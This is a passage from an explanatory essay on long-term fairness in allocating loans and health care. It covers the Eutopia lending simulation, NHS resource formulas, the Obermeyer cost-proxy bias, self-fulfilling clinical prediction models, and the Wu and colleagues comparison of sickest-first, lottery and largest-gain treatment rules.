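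The lender in Eutopia is a program that learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning). In the main version, it also estimates how its decisions will change who applies later. Palit and colleagues trained it for 1,000 episodes of 200 steps each, then ran it for another 3,000 episodes while it continued to learn. They repeated every experiment ten times with different random numbers. They penalized some lenders for unequal approval rates among creditworthy applicants, and others for unequal average wealth. The penalty normally rose while the inequality was above a set limit and fell when it was below.

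| Lender | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's wealth growth ÷ women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 |
| Equal approval rates | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 |
| Equal wealth, adjustable penalty | 1.30 | 72 | 1.06 |
| Equal wealth, fixed penalty | 4.91 | 46.5 | 1.05 |
| Approves everyone | 1.13 | 3,263 | 10.2 |

Equal approval rates made almost no difference to the wealth gap. The lender approved 65% of applications from each group, but men submitted 5.8 million and women 1.5 million, so the average man received four times as many loans. Once the lender met its target, the penalty fell almost to zero, within 40 episodes, and the lender then behaved much like one that maximized only profit. By the end, 12% of men but under 2% of women received a loan in each episode. Almost a quarter of men and a fifth of women never received a loan.

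A penalty on unequal wealth kept working because men applied for loans more often, which kept reopening the gap. With a fixed penalty, men and women applied almost equally often and only 1% of each group never got a loan, but the lender gave up a third of the maximum profit. The gap still grew from 13.2 to 46.5, while each group's average wealth rose by roughly 750. Measuring wealth was not enough to prevent a large gap. When a lender was rewarded for raising the poorer group's wealth but not penalised for the gap, women overtook men and the final gap was 3,082 in women's favour.

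The loss of profit was modest only with the fixed penalty, whose size Palit and colleagues chose from earlier training. With the adjustable penalty, profit was 83% below the maximum. The small final gaps understate the differences within runs, because men finished ahead in some runs and women in others, and opposite gaps cancel out in the average. With the adjustable penalty, the gap averaged 72 when opposite gaps cancelled out, but its average size within a run was 252. When Palit and colleagues doubled the strength of the population's response, that average size rose to about 1,200, and the gap varied widely between runs.

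One lending study concludes that long-term equality requires a lender that anticipates how people will respond, but its own results cast doubt on this. A learning method that ignored those responses, combined with an adjustable penalty on unequal wealth, ended with an average gap of 8 and a profit of 5.26 million. It approved the safer half of applicants in each group, so loans still went mainly to wealthier people. The evidence for measuring wealth is stronger than the evidence for learning methods that anticipate responses.

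Eutopia omits some of the dangers of borrowing. Wealth never falls, even after a default, and people can take any number of loans. The model therefore can't capture Liu and colleagues' main concern, that too many loans can damage the people who receive them. Health, by contrast, declines without treatment and has a ceiling. Because that ceiling limits how much the healthier group's gains can widen a health gap, a large gap usually means that the sicker group is deteriorating.

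People may also seek care for different reasons than they seek loans. Illness gives them more reason to visit a clinic, but distance, cost or frailty can keep them away, so a group whose health falls behind might come more often or less often. Eutopia's figures therefore don't transfer to health care, but the same arithmetic applies, so a clinic that treats the same share of each group's visitors can still give one group far more care.

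### Equal in each period, unequal in total

Even among people who apply, two groups can have equal rates in every period but very unequal totals. *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a bank and two groups of applicants.

| Loans approved | Period 1 | Period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue group | 0 of 1 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 101 |
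| Red group | 0 of 100 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 101 |
| Difference in rates | 0 | 0 | 99/101 |

The bank approves no applicants in the first period and all of them in the second, so the two groups have equal approval rates in each period. Over both periods together, it approves 99% of blue applications and 1% of red ones, a difference of 98 percentage points, because most red applicants applied in the first period and most blue applicants in the second.

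Comparing rates period by period also gives people different weights. Approving one of the 100 red applicants in the first period changes the red approval rate for that period by 1 percentage point, while approving the only red applicant in the second period changes it by 100 points. If the bank moved the single red approval to the first period, the differences between the groups' rates would become 1 point and 100 points. A test that adds up these differences would then indicate bias, although the red group would still have 1 approval out of 101. A bank trying to pass the test would have a reason to refuse red applicants in the first period.

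Xu and colleagues instead add up approvals and applications over time, then divide total approvals by total applications. Their method can define these counts differently, for instance by counting only people who would repay, and can give later periods less weight.

The same arithmetic applies to a clinic whose supplies run out in the month when most patients from one district fall ill. Totals across months would reveal the inequality that does not show in monthly rates. But if early and late treatments count equally, the total leaves out any harm that patients suffer while they wait. A group's overall rate can also rise when people give up. If all 100 red applicants had returned in the second period and the bank had still approved only one, the group's rate would have been 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 101.

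### Separating a clinic's effect from other causes

A gap between two groups' total gains doesn't show what caused it. Creager (2019) proposed using causal diagrams, in which arrows run from each cause to its effects, to compare models of long-term fairness that researchers had built separately for lending, hiring and other fields. In *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, Lear and Zhang (2025) use such a diagram to divide the gap into three parts.

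They compare the actual allocation rule with a rule that never treats anyone. They also calculate a hybrid, in which people move between health states as they do under the actual rule, but each period's gain is what they would have had without treatment in that period. If *V* is a group's expected total gain, then

*V*(actual) = [*V*(actual) − *V*(hybrid)] + [*V*(hybrid) − *V*(never)] + *V*(never).

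The first bracket is the direct effect of each treatment in the period when it is given. The second is the delayed effect of earlier treatments, which put people in different states. The last term is what would have happened anyway, which Lear and Zhang call the spurious effect, though "background" is a plainer name. Subtracting one group's figures from the other's gives the three parts of the gap.

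Suppose patients C and D both start at health 6 and each get one treatment over two months, C in the first month and D in the second. Treatment adds 2 points. In a month without treatment, C loses 1 point if their health is 6 or above and 2 points if it is lower. D lives in damp housing and loses 1 point more than C would at the same health.

| Change in health over two months | C | D | C minus D |
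|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Hybrid | −2 | −5 | +3 |
| Never treated | −3 | −5 | +2 |
| Direct effect | +3 | +5 | −2 |
| Delayed effect | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Background | −3 | −5 | +2 |

C finishes one point ahead. The damp housing accounts for two points in C's favour. C gains another point because early treatment kept C's health above 6, where it declines more slowly. The direct effect of treatment favours D by two points, because D was treated when D would otherwise have lost three. An auditor who saw only the final gap might blame the clinic, although the gap would have been twice as large without any treatment.

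A different split between direct and delayed effects doesn't show that either patient was better or worse off. If D had been treated first and C second, both would have finished with the same health as before, but the direct part of the gap would have been 0 and the delayed part −1. The background part would still have been 2, though the clinic could give D more treatments to make up for the housing.

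C and D start equal, but real groups seldom do. To include a starting gap, Lear and Zhang add an imaginary earlier period in which both groups have the same distribution of qualifications, and count the later difference between them as part of the total. This assumes that nothing else influences both a person's group and their starting qualifications. That is doubtful in health care, where a family's income affects a patient's health and may also influence which district the patient lives in.

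Lear and Zhang tested their method in a version of the Google team's lending simulator in which some credit scores also drifted up or down regardless of the lender's decisions. Training the lender to reduce the total gap changed the direct effect more than the delayed one. They also tested benefit fairness, which requires that people who would benefit equally from treatment have equal chances of getting it. Enforcing this rule more strictly reduced the direct part of the gap, but the rule removes that part completely only if both groups spend similar amounts of time at each level of potential benefit. Otherwise, a clinic could follow the rule exactly and still do more for one group than for the other.

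The formula applies to health as readily as to lending, but it requires knowing how each group's health would have changed without care, which most clinics don't know. Researchers can find this in a simulation by running it again without treatment. A clinic would have to estimate it, because it can't withhold an effective treatment for months to find out. Trials with an untreated group can supply some of these figures, but they may not cover later rounds of treatment or the groups the clinic wants to compare.

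## When past care shapes the record of need

To estimate how patients would have fared without care, a clinic has to start from its records, and care itself produces most of them. Visits, diagnoses, test results and bills exist only for people whom somebody saw. Four distortions can result:

- A service infers need from past use, so people who received little care appear to need little.
- Treatment works, so the people who received it appear to have been at low risk.
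- Doctors withhold treatment because a patient's predicted chances are poor, and the patient's death then seems to confirm the prediction.
- Nobody follows up the people who go untreated, so the service can't tell how much treatment added.

### Hospital budgets in England

Past use helped to set English hospital budgets for years. The National Health Service (NHS) began in 1948 with more hospitals in the richer parts of the country, and each region's later budgets built on what it already spent. In the early 1970s the government brought in the Crossman formula, which set half of a region's budget by population, a quarter by its number of hospital beds and a quarter by how much people used its hospitals (Gorsky and Millward, 2018, *Resource Allocation for Equity in the British National Health Service, 1948-89*). Hospital use tends to follow supply, so half of the formula favoured regions that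 already had more hospitals.

Suppose East and West have equal populations, but West's people are sicker and need 55% of all hospital care. West has only 40% of the beds and therefore 40% of the cases. The formula gives West

0.5 × 50% + 0.25 × 40% + 0.25 × 40% = 45%.

West's share stays at 45% as long as the beds stay where they are. If West could immediately turn each budget into beds and cases, its share would rise to 47.5% and then 48.75%, but it would never pass 50%, because the formula doesn't measure illness. But hospitals take years to build. A separate payment for running new buildings also favoured southern regions, which had built more.

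In 1975 the government set up the Resource Allocation Working Party (RAWP) to find a better method. Its formula, published the following year, started from each region's population, adjusted for age and sex. The adjustment used national rates of hospital use, so a region gained little by treating more of its own people. For most services, RAWP then multiplied by the standardised mortality ratio, the number of deaths in a region divided by the number expected if people of each age and sex died at the national rate. If the ratio were 1.1 in West and 0.9 in East, West would get 55% of the money for those services.

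In the Socialist Health Association's *Information And the Resource Allocation Working Party* (2013), Walter Holland, a member of the working party, recalls that it chose deaths as a measure of need partly because politicians could not manipulate the figures. Critics objected that much care, such as hip and hernia operations, goes to people who are not dying. Holland replies that the conditions these operations treat vary little between regions. Others pointed out that nobody had shown that 10% more deaths meant a 10% greater need for care.

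Between 1979 and 1989, the spread of regional budgets around their RAWP targets narrowed from 22% to about 11%, according to Gorsky and Millward. This is evidence that funding became fairer by RAWP's own measure, but it doesn't show that health improved. RAWP warned in its report that the money might not soon reduce illness, because health services probably had little influence on how common many of the main fatal conditions were. This weak link made death rates a safer measure of need. If hospitals barely affect death rates, having good hospitals won't make a region look much less needy.

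The government replaced the formula in 1989. The review behind the change again estimated need from hospital use, this time adjusting for the supply of facilities, and ministers halved the effect of mortality. Critics said the adjustment for supply was inadequate. Holland helped to design the earlier formula and is not a neutral judge of its successors, but a planner does have to know how much supply affects hospital use in order to remove that effect.

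### Cost as a stand-in for illness

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues reported a similar distortion in a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at one academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients with the top 3% of risk scores qualified automatically, and doctors considered the rest of the top 45%.

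The program predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year without using race. At any given score, Black and White patients went on to cost roughly the same, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distance, distrust and discrimination kept some Black patients from care. At the cut-off for automatic help, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, so the program would have failed a fairness test based on health, although it would have passed the same test based on cost.

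The study's best-known figure is that correcting the bias would raise the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. It comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until patients from both groups at the cut-off were equally ill. The simulation never gave places to sick White patients below the cut-off, so a health service that ranked everyone by illness would get a different share. Obermeyer and colleagues' second experiment is a better guide. They trained three new models on the same patients and changed only what each one predicted.

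| What the model predicts | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had drawn patients at random from each level of risk score. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Predicting a mixture of health and cost cut that excess to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues hoped to include such improvements in a later version of the product.

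Later work has mostly examined how to catch the problem earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) found the same pattern with a different test. High-risk Black and White patients differed when risk was defined by cost, but not detectably when it was defined by chronic conditions. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost, which reliably measures how much care people use, would have passed a conventional validity check. According to *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026), the health system could have found the error before using the program by comparing predicted costs with clinical records for each group. It could not have known in advance who would enrol, because enrolment also depends on trust, language and contact with patients.

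A count of chronic conditions also depends on past care, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor receives fewer diagnoses. A model's inputs can have the same flaw. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* cites a stroke model whose predictors included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. None of these has much to do with strokes, but all are more common in the records of people who use a lot of care.

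### When treatment hides the risk

Suppose a model gives 100 hospital patients a 40% risk of a dangerous fall in blood pressure, and the hospital treats everyone whose risk is above 30%. Treatment halves the risk, so 20 patients suffer the fall instead of 40, and the forecast will look too high. If the developers retrain the model on the new outcomes, it will predict 20% for similar patients, the hospital will stop treating them, and the rate will return to 40 in every 100.

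*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop in a hypothetical model for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The paper notes that the models that lead to the most successful treatment may look the least accurate afterwards, so hospitals may abandon them.

The same error can mislead a planner who compares groups. If two wards have equally ill patients but only one treats them, the records show a risk of 20% in the treated ward and 40% in the untreated one. A planner who trusts those records would move treatment away from the ward where it is working.

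### When a prediction brings about the outcome

Balcarcel and colleagues also describe a loop in the opposite direction. A model predicts 9% survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital refuses ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to anyone whose predicted survival is below 10%. These patients die without it, and the model, retrained on their deaths, then predicts 0% survival.

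A treatment could have been useful even though the original survival rate was 9%. Suppose 30 of 100 earlier patients had received ECMO and nine of those 30 survived, while everyone else died. Survival would have been 9% overall but 30% among patients who received ECMO.

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove for a simple case that checking the model's accuracy may not reveal the harm. They measure accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

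Their example is a cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to dying patients because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour, and reserves treatment for patients who are likely to live longest. Those are the patients with slow-growing tumours, but radiotherapy works better on fast-growing ones. With invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind, and assuming that radiotherapy does nothing for slow tumours, the result might be:

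| Rule | Alive at six months, slow tumours | Alive at six months, fast tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Treat slow tumours only | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die, and the model looks better because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the AUC cannot fall under these conditions:

- there are two groups of patients, and the mix of patients stays the same;
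- doctors used to treat everyone or no one;
- the new rule treats only the group with the better predicted survival;
- treatment harms neither group;
- some patients in each group survive and some die, both before and after the change.

Patients come to harm if doctors used to treat everyone and the group that loses treatment was benefiting from it. If doctors used to treat no one, the same rule adds a helpful treatment for the group with the better outlook, and the AUC rises for a good reason. A change in AUC therefore means little without knowing what doctors did before. In a two-group model where outcomes do change, the possibilities are:

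| Before the model | Patients treated under the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | Those with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| No one treated | Those with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone treated | Those with a poor outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| No one treated | Those with a poor outlook | Harm | Benefit |

Calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, is more revealing. The radiotherapy model predicted that 40% of patients with fast tumours would survive, but only 20% did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, either no group's treatment changed or the change made no difference to survival. Poor calibration can therefore indicate either harm or success. In this simple setting, the direction of the error shows which, since patients do worse than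 predicted in the radiotherapy example and better in the sepsis example. In a real hospital, other treatments and the mix of patients also change, which makes the direction harder to interpret.

The proof doesn't cover a service that already treated only some patients, as is usual when treatment is scarce. But in simulations with moderate treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful rules that raised the AUC by more than 0.1, including some where treatment helped one group and hurt the other.

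There is much less evidence from models in actual use. Doctors do withhold treatment on the basis of predictions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite scores for small cell lung cancer designed to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that seems futile. But their radiotherapy case is hypothetical, as are the ECMO and sepsis cases. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (2025) reports that SCORE2, a heart-risk score used across Europe, performs worse in the Netherlands for poorer people and people of non-Dutch origin, but this doesn't show that using the score caused the error. Ordinary monitoring is unlikely to settle the question, since van Amsterdam and colleagues found that American and European regulators' guidance concentrates on predictive accuracy.

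### Patients whose outcomes nobody sees

Suppose a clinic treats 100 patients from each of two villages, and 60 recover in the first and 40 in the second. If 50 of the patients from the first village and 10 from the second would have recovered without treatment, treatment added 10 recoveries in the first and 30 in the second. But the clinic never follows up the people it turns away, so its records show only that more treated patients recovered in the first village. It therefore can't apply a largest-gain rule, which would favour the second village.

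Implanted defibrillators, which stop fatal heart rhythms, show how large the gap can be. In *Lowering the Cost of Healthcare*, Obermeyer (2025) told a US congressional committee that two-thirds of these devices never fire, while over 300,000 Americans a year die suddenly from such rhythms. A device that never fires is evidence of a wasted operation. There is no similar record for patients whose risk doctors never suspected, and a death certificate doesn't show whether a defibrillator would have saved them.

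Obermeyer's team has trained a model to find such patients from recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Obermeyer wants regulators to judge models like this mainly by how well they predict outcomes in new and representative data, and co-founded a company that is helping to build such tests. In a footnote to the testimony, Obermeyer accepts that only a randomised trial can show a model's effect on patients' health. Van Amsterdam and colleagues' result makes this caveat important.

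### What each remedy costs

Predicting something other than cost is the easiest remedy, because developers can keep the rest of the model. In Obermeyer and colleagues' experiment, the model that predicted chronic conditions found patients who accounted for 12.1% of all costs, against 16.5% for the model that predicted cost. A health system that runs the programme partly to save money would therefore reach less of the spending it hopes to reduce. The new target also leaves out illnesses that nobody has diagnosed.

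Recording treatment lets a model make two predictions for each patient, one with treatment and one without. In the ECMO example, these would be 30% and 0% instead of a single 9%. But if doctors gave ECMO to the 30 strongest patients, some of the difference reflects their strength. Balcarcel and colleagues say that such models need high-quality data, ideally from trials, or strong assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests a simpler correction, giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This leaves less data for the model to learn from, and patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction are probably not typical.

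Randomisation avoids the need to guess doctors' reasons. A hospital group can give the model to some teams at random and not others, then compare their patients' outcomes. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that these trials are expensive, can raise ethical problems and may take so long that the model is out of date by the end. The trials also test the model and the doctors' response together, so they don't show which patients benefit from treatment.

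To learn how patients below the cut-off would fare with ECMO, a hospital could set aside a few ECMO places and draw lots for them among those patients. Each place would be taken from a patient whom the usual rule would have treated, and a few places might not be enough. If the true survival rate with ECMO were 30%, there would be a 17% chance that the first five patients all died, and the hospital might wrongly conclude that its cut-off was right. With ten patients, the chance that all died falls to 3%.

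Politics can rule out randomisation. Before RAWP began its work, Holland's research unit proposed giving extra money to randomly chosen health authorities, including some with high death rates, to find out whether the money improved health. The health minister, David Owen, found the idea interesting but politically impossible. England then moved money between regions for more than a decade without running the experiment.

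A service can also measure health directly by examining or surveying a random sample of the whole population, including people who never visit a doctor. This reduces the bias from unequal use of care, but it costs money that could have paid for treatment, and the people who are hardest to reach may not take part. The results also reflect the effects of treatment. A patient whose tablets keep their blood pressure normal will look healthy, so surveyors have to ask about treatment as well.

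## Treating the sickest or those who gain most

Even a clinic with perfect records would have to choose between treating the sickest patient and treating the one who would benefit most. If the sickest patients respond poorly to treatment, a sickest-first rule gives up a large improvement for a small one. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (2026) traces this objection to the economists Kenneth Arrow and John Harsanyi, who in the 1970s criticised maximin for letting a tiny gain to the worst-off person outweigh large losses to others.

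Studies that choose recipients only once disagree about how much total benefit is lost by treating the sickest instead of those who would gain most. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) reanalysed five randomised trials. Two were medical, testing licorice solution for sore throats after surgery and acupuncture for chronic headaches. In most of the five, people with a worse outlook gained more on average, but the estimates were too noisy to be sure. Predictions of who would gain most were seldom accurate enough to do better than helping those at highest risk. When Sharma and Wilder simulated accurate predictions by giving the model some outcomes in advance, choosing by predicted gain produced a larger total benefit than choosing by risk in every trial.

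*Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) found that choosing recipients of Kenyan cash transfers by deprivation alone made sense only if the planner had an extremely strong preference for redistribution. By contrast, *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) found that transfers designed to bring people up to the poverty line produced only about 1% less welfare than transfers designed to maximise it. Its welfare measure, the average logarithm of consumption, favours gains to the poor, so simply adding up everyone's gains could show a larger loss.

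### When neglect makes people more fragile

The comparison can change when the choice recurs and people who go without help keep losing ground. Wu and colleagues study this case in *Policy Design in Long-Run Welfare Dynamics*, using the equation from the first section, in which treatment brings an expected gain *f* and its absence an expected loss *g*. There are *N* people and *M* treatments per period, with at most one treatment each. The main result rests on three assumptions about *f* and *g*:

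- The return *f* rises with welfare, or at least never falls, so better-off people gain more from help.
- The decay *g* falls with welfare, or at least never rises, so worse-off people lose more without help.
- The highest and lowest values of *f* and *g* are the same for everyone.

The model extends Radner and Rothschild's *On the allocation of effort* (1975), which concerns a manager who has several projects but can work on only one at a time. Each project improves at a constant average rate while the manager works on it and declines at a constant average rate otherwise. Radner's *Satisficing*, a lecture on the same work, describes the results of always working on the project in the worst state. If the manager has enough time for all the projects, they all end up growing at the same rate. If any rule gives every project a chance of never falling to zero, this one does too.

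There is enough time to go round when each person can be treated often enough to keep their welfare steady. This means treating them in a share *s* of periods such that *s f* = (1 − *s*) *g*, which gives *s* = *g* / (*f* + *g*). For patients A and B, *s* is 1 / (2 + 1), or a third each. Together they need two-thirds of a treatment a month, and their clinic can provide one a month.

In Wu and colleagues' model *f* and *g* vary, so the safe calculation uses the lowest return and the highest decay. The treatments must exceed what *N* people would need in that worst case:

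*M* > *N g*_max / (*f*_min + *g*_max), or equivalently *M f*_min > (*N* − *M*) *g*_max.

Wu and colleagues call this the survival condition. When it holds, the people who receive treatment gain more in total than the others lose, even if everyone is in the worst state. Suppose there are ten people and two treatments a month, and that *f* rises from 9 to 10 as welfare improves while *g* falls from 2 to 1. The two treated people then gain at least 18 points in total and the eight untreated people lose at most 16, so the condition narrowly holds.

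### The two growth rates

Wu and colleagues judge an allocation rule by the average rate at which people's welfare grows in the very long run. Under the sickest-first rule (here, treating whoever has the lowest welfare), nobody stays behind for long. Everyone's welfare eventually rises without limit, so returns reach their highest value and decay its lowest:

sickest-first growth = [*M f*_max − (*N* − *M*) *g*_min] / *N*.

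The largest-gain rule treats whoever has the highest *f* + *g*. If that sum rises with welfare, the rule picks people who are already doing well. Treatment then improves their welfare further, which makes them likely to come first again next time. A run of bad luck can cost them their place, but whoever replaces them has some chance of keeping it for ever. Sooner or later the same *M* people receive every treatment, while everyone else sinks to where decay is fastest:

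largest-gain growth = [*M f*_max − (*N* − *M*) *g*_max] / *N*.

Subtracting the second rate from the first leaves

difference = (*N* − *M*)/*N* × (*g*_max − *g*_min).

With the numbers above, average welfare grows by (20 − 8)/10 = 1.2 points a month under the sickest-first rule and (20 − 16)/10 = 0.4 under the largest-gain rule. Over 100 months, everyone gains 120 points under sickest-first. Average welfare also rises under the largest-gain rule, but two people gain 1,000 points each while the other eight steadily get worse off, losing 200 each.

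In this example, the largest-gain rule may produce a tie, because a treatment is worth 9 + 2 = 11 points to someone at the bottom and 10 + 1 = 11 to someone at the top. Wu and colleagues settle ties by choosing whoever comes first on a fixed list, which also keeps the same two people in treatment. If the highest return were 11 instead of 10, better-off people would gain strictly more, and the two rates would be 1.4 and 0.6, still 0.8 apart. Wu and colleagues prove the same long-run rate for two simpler rules, one that treats whoever is best off and one that treats whoever has the highest *f*.

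### Why a lottery does as well

The return *f* cancels out of the difference between the two rates because, under both rules, the people treated eventually get the highest return. The rules differ only in how much everyone else loses. Sickest-first does better because it keeps people away from the low welfare levels where they would lose the most.

A lottery can do that too. If *M* people chosen at random receive treatment each period, each person gets *M*/*N* of the treatments on average. Under the survival condition, that share is enough to lift everyone, and Wu and colleagues prove that the long-run growth rate is the same as under sickest-first. Their theorem is therefore a reason to avoid leaving the same people out forever, but it gives no reason to prefer sickest-first to a lottery.

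The lottery does take longer to reach that rate. In a simulation with 206 people, it lagged well behind sickest-first when there was one treatment per period, but not when there were ten. Both rules need less information than the largest-gain rule, which requires estimating every person's *f* and *g* in every period, and the lottery needs no information about anyone's welfare.

### The early lead of the largest-gain rule

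The largest-gain rule does better at first because its disadvantages take time to build up. Suppose the highest return is 11, and five of the ten people start at the top of the range and five at the bottom. In the first month, the largest-gain rule treats two of the better-off people, who gain 22 points in total. The other three better-off people lose 3 and the five at the bottom lose 10, so the average rises by 0.9. Sickest-first treats two people at the bottom, who gain 18 in total. The other three at the bottom lose 6 and the five better-off people lose 5, so the average rises by only 0.7.

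In later months, the three better-off people who go untreated under the largest-gain rule decline to the bottom, and that rule's rate falls towards 0.6. Under sickest-first, the people at the bottom improve to levels where decay is slower, and the rate rises towards 1.4.

Wu and colleagues ran a larger version that started from American household survey data on income. They combined 39,720 people into 206 simulated individuals and counted every $1,000 as one unit of welfare. The largest-gain rule led for the first few hundred periods, then sickest-first overtook it and stayed ahead. If a period were a month, 300 periods would be 25 years, so which rule a government prefers could depend on how far ahead it looks.

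Only the starting incomes came from the survey. Wu and colleagues invented the returns and decay to satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The simulation shows how long the theorem's effect might take to appear, but it isn't evidence that American incomes behave this way. In another simulation, they let the limits of *f* and *g* differ between people. After 6,000 periods, sickest-first still tended to beat treating the best-off, as long as people did not differ too much. Sickest-first did better when decay sped up more at low welfare.

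### When there is too little treatment

The result reverses when treatment is so scarce that no rule can sustain everyone's health. Under Wu and colleagues' ruin condition, *M f*_max < (*N* − *M*) *g*_min, the group's average health falls even when everyone is in the best state. Treating the sickest first then lets everyone decline together, until each treatment produces only the smallest gain, *f*_min. The largest-gain rule keeps *M* people in the best state, where each treatment produces the largest gain, *f*_max. Everyone else declines at the maximum rate under both rules, so the largest-gain rule leads by *M*/*N* × (*f*_max − *f*_min).

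The table uses the original numbers, with *f* between 9 and 10 and *g* between 1 and 2.

| People and treatments | Condition | Sickest-first growth | Largest-gain growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people, 2 treatments | Survival | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 10 people, 1 treatment | Neither | Undecided | −0.8 |
| 20 people, 1 treatment | Ruin | −1.45 | −1.40 |

Wu and colleagues leave the middle case open, and an example suggests why it is difficult. With ten people and one treatment, sickest-first would raise the average by 0.1 a month if everyone were at the top of the range, but lower it by 0.9 a month if everyone were at the bottom. Sickest-first can therefore do better or worse than the largest-gain rule depending on where people start and on early luck.

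The largest-gain rule's lead under ruin is also small, at 0.05 points a month. It applies only to the share of people who receive treatment, which is low whenever ruin is a risk. A planner needs to be confident that the ruin condition holds before abandoning 19 people out of 20 for so small a gain.

### Other patterns of return and decay

Wu and colleagues also simulated other combinations of return and decay, keeping the survival condition and the common limits. They compared two rules that favour people in need (those with the lowest welfare or the fastest decay) with the three rules that favour the largest gain, the highest return or the highest welfare.

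| | Better-off gain more from treatment | Everyone gains the same | Worse-off gain more from treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse-off lose more without it | Need-based rules win | Need-based rules and some of the others share the lead | Need-based rules and some of the others share the lead |
| Everyone loses the same | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Better-off lose more without it | The other rules win | The other rules win | Some of the other rules win |

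"Gain" in the table means the return *f*, without the avoided decay. Which rule does better depends largely on the pattern of decay. If worse-off people both lose more without treatment and gain more from it, the largest-gain rule also selects the worst-off, so the two rules don't conflict. If better-off people lose more, the average grows faster when most people's health declines, because people at the bottom lose little each month, but few planners would want that outcome.

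In a separate variation, closer to the case of patients too ill to respond well, the benefit of treatment rises with welfare up to a threshold and then falls, so people in the middle gain most. Wu and colleagues had in mind an Austrian algorithm from 2020 that directed most job-seeking support to people with middling prospects. For this variation, they prove only that sickest-first has some chance of doing at least as well as the largest-gain rule. The proof also requires everyone to have identical *f* and *g*, and treatment to be more beneficial at the very highest welfare than at the very lowest.

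### Does the result hold for patients?

Wu and colleagues do not apply their theorem to health. The argument below is an inference from their model and uses invented patients.

Health has a ceiling, so every long-run growth rate is zero and comparisons have to use levels of health instead. The largest-gain rule would have abandoned most people in the income model, but here the ceiling can stop it from settling on one person, because a patient in full health has little left to gain. Suppose patient A starts at 8 and patient B at 4, and ties go to the healthier patient. Under this rule, A receives treatment in the first month, B in the next two and A again in the fourth. A ends at 10 and B at 6.

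In the income model, someone whose welfare falls below zero stays in the population and may recover. The survival condition means only that some rule gives everyone a chance of never falling below zero. In health care, a patient can die during a run of lost draws, as B could under the monthly coin toss, and then no later treatment can make up for the loss. Sickest-first therefore has an advantage over a lottery that the growth rates don't reflect.

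Death also limits the harm from neglect, because patients can lose only the health they have. In the income model, the people left out keep losing forever, and those endless losses produce the whole advantage of sickest-first. Sickest-first can still do far better if it keeps ten people well while another rule keeps only two alive, but that comparison depends on counting the health of the dead as zero.

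The greatest difficulty is that some very sick patients gain little from treatment. In the earlier variant, where treatment only holds patients below 5 steady, B needs it every month to avoid getting worse, and A needs it one month in three. Together they need one and a third treatments a month, and the clinic has one. Sickest-first then harms both patients:

| After | Sickest-first | Largest-gain, ties to the sicker patient |
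|---|---|---|
| 4 months | A 4, B 4 | A 9, B 2 |
| 7 months | A 3, B 2 | A 10, B dead |
| 11 months | A 1, B dead | A 10, B dead |

B lives four months longer under sickest-first. In exchange, A falls below 5, where treatment can no longer restore any health, and stays at 1 even with treatment every month. (When the two are equally ill, the table assumes that sickest-first treats A.)

One patient like B can make the survival condition fail for a whole group. In the example with ten people and two treatments a month, nine of them together need at most 1.64 treatments a month. If the tenth gains only half a point from treatment and loses 2 points without it, that person needs 0.8 treatments a month. The total of 2.44 is more than the two the clinic has, although the clinic could easily keep the other nine well.

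Research on income support has found a similar problem. Ikegami, Carter and colleagues (2018), in *Poverty Traps and the Social Protection Paradox*, simulated 300 households in an economy modelled on the drylands of northern Kenya. Households with enough livestock or other assets can build up more, while many below a threshold stay poor. The paper compared two aid programmes. One gave most to the poorest. The other first helped households that a shock had just pushed below the threshold, then others that could still climb above it, and gave the poorest only what was left.

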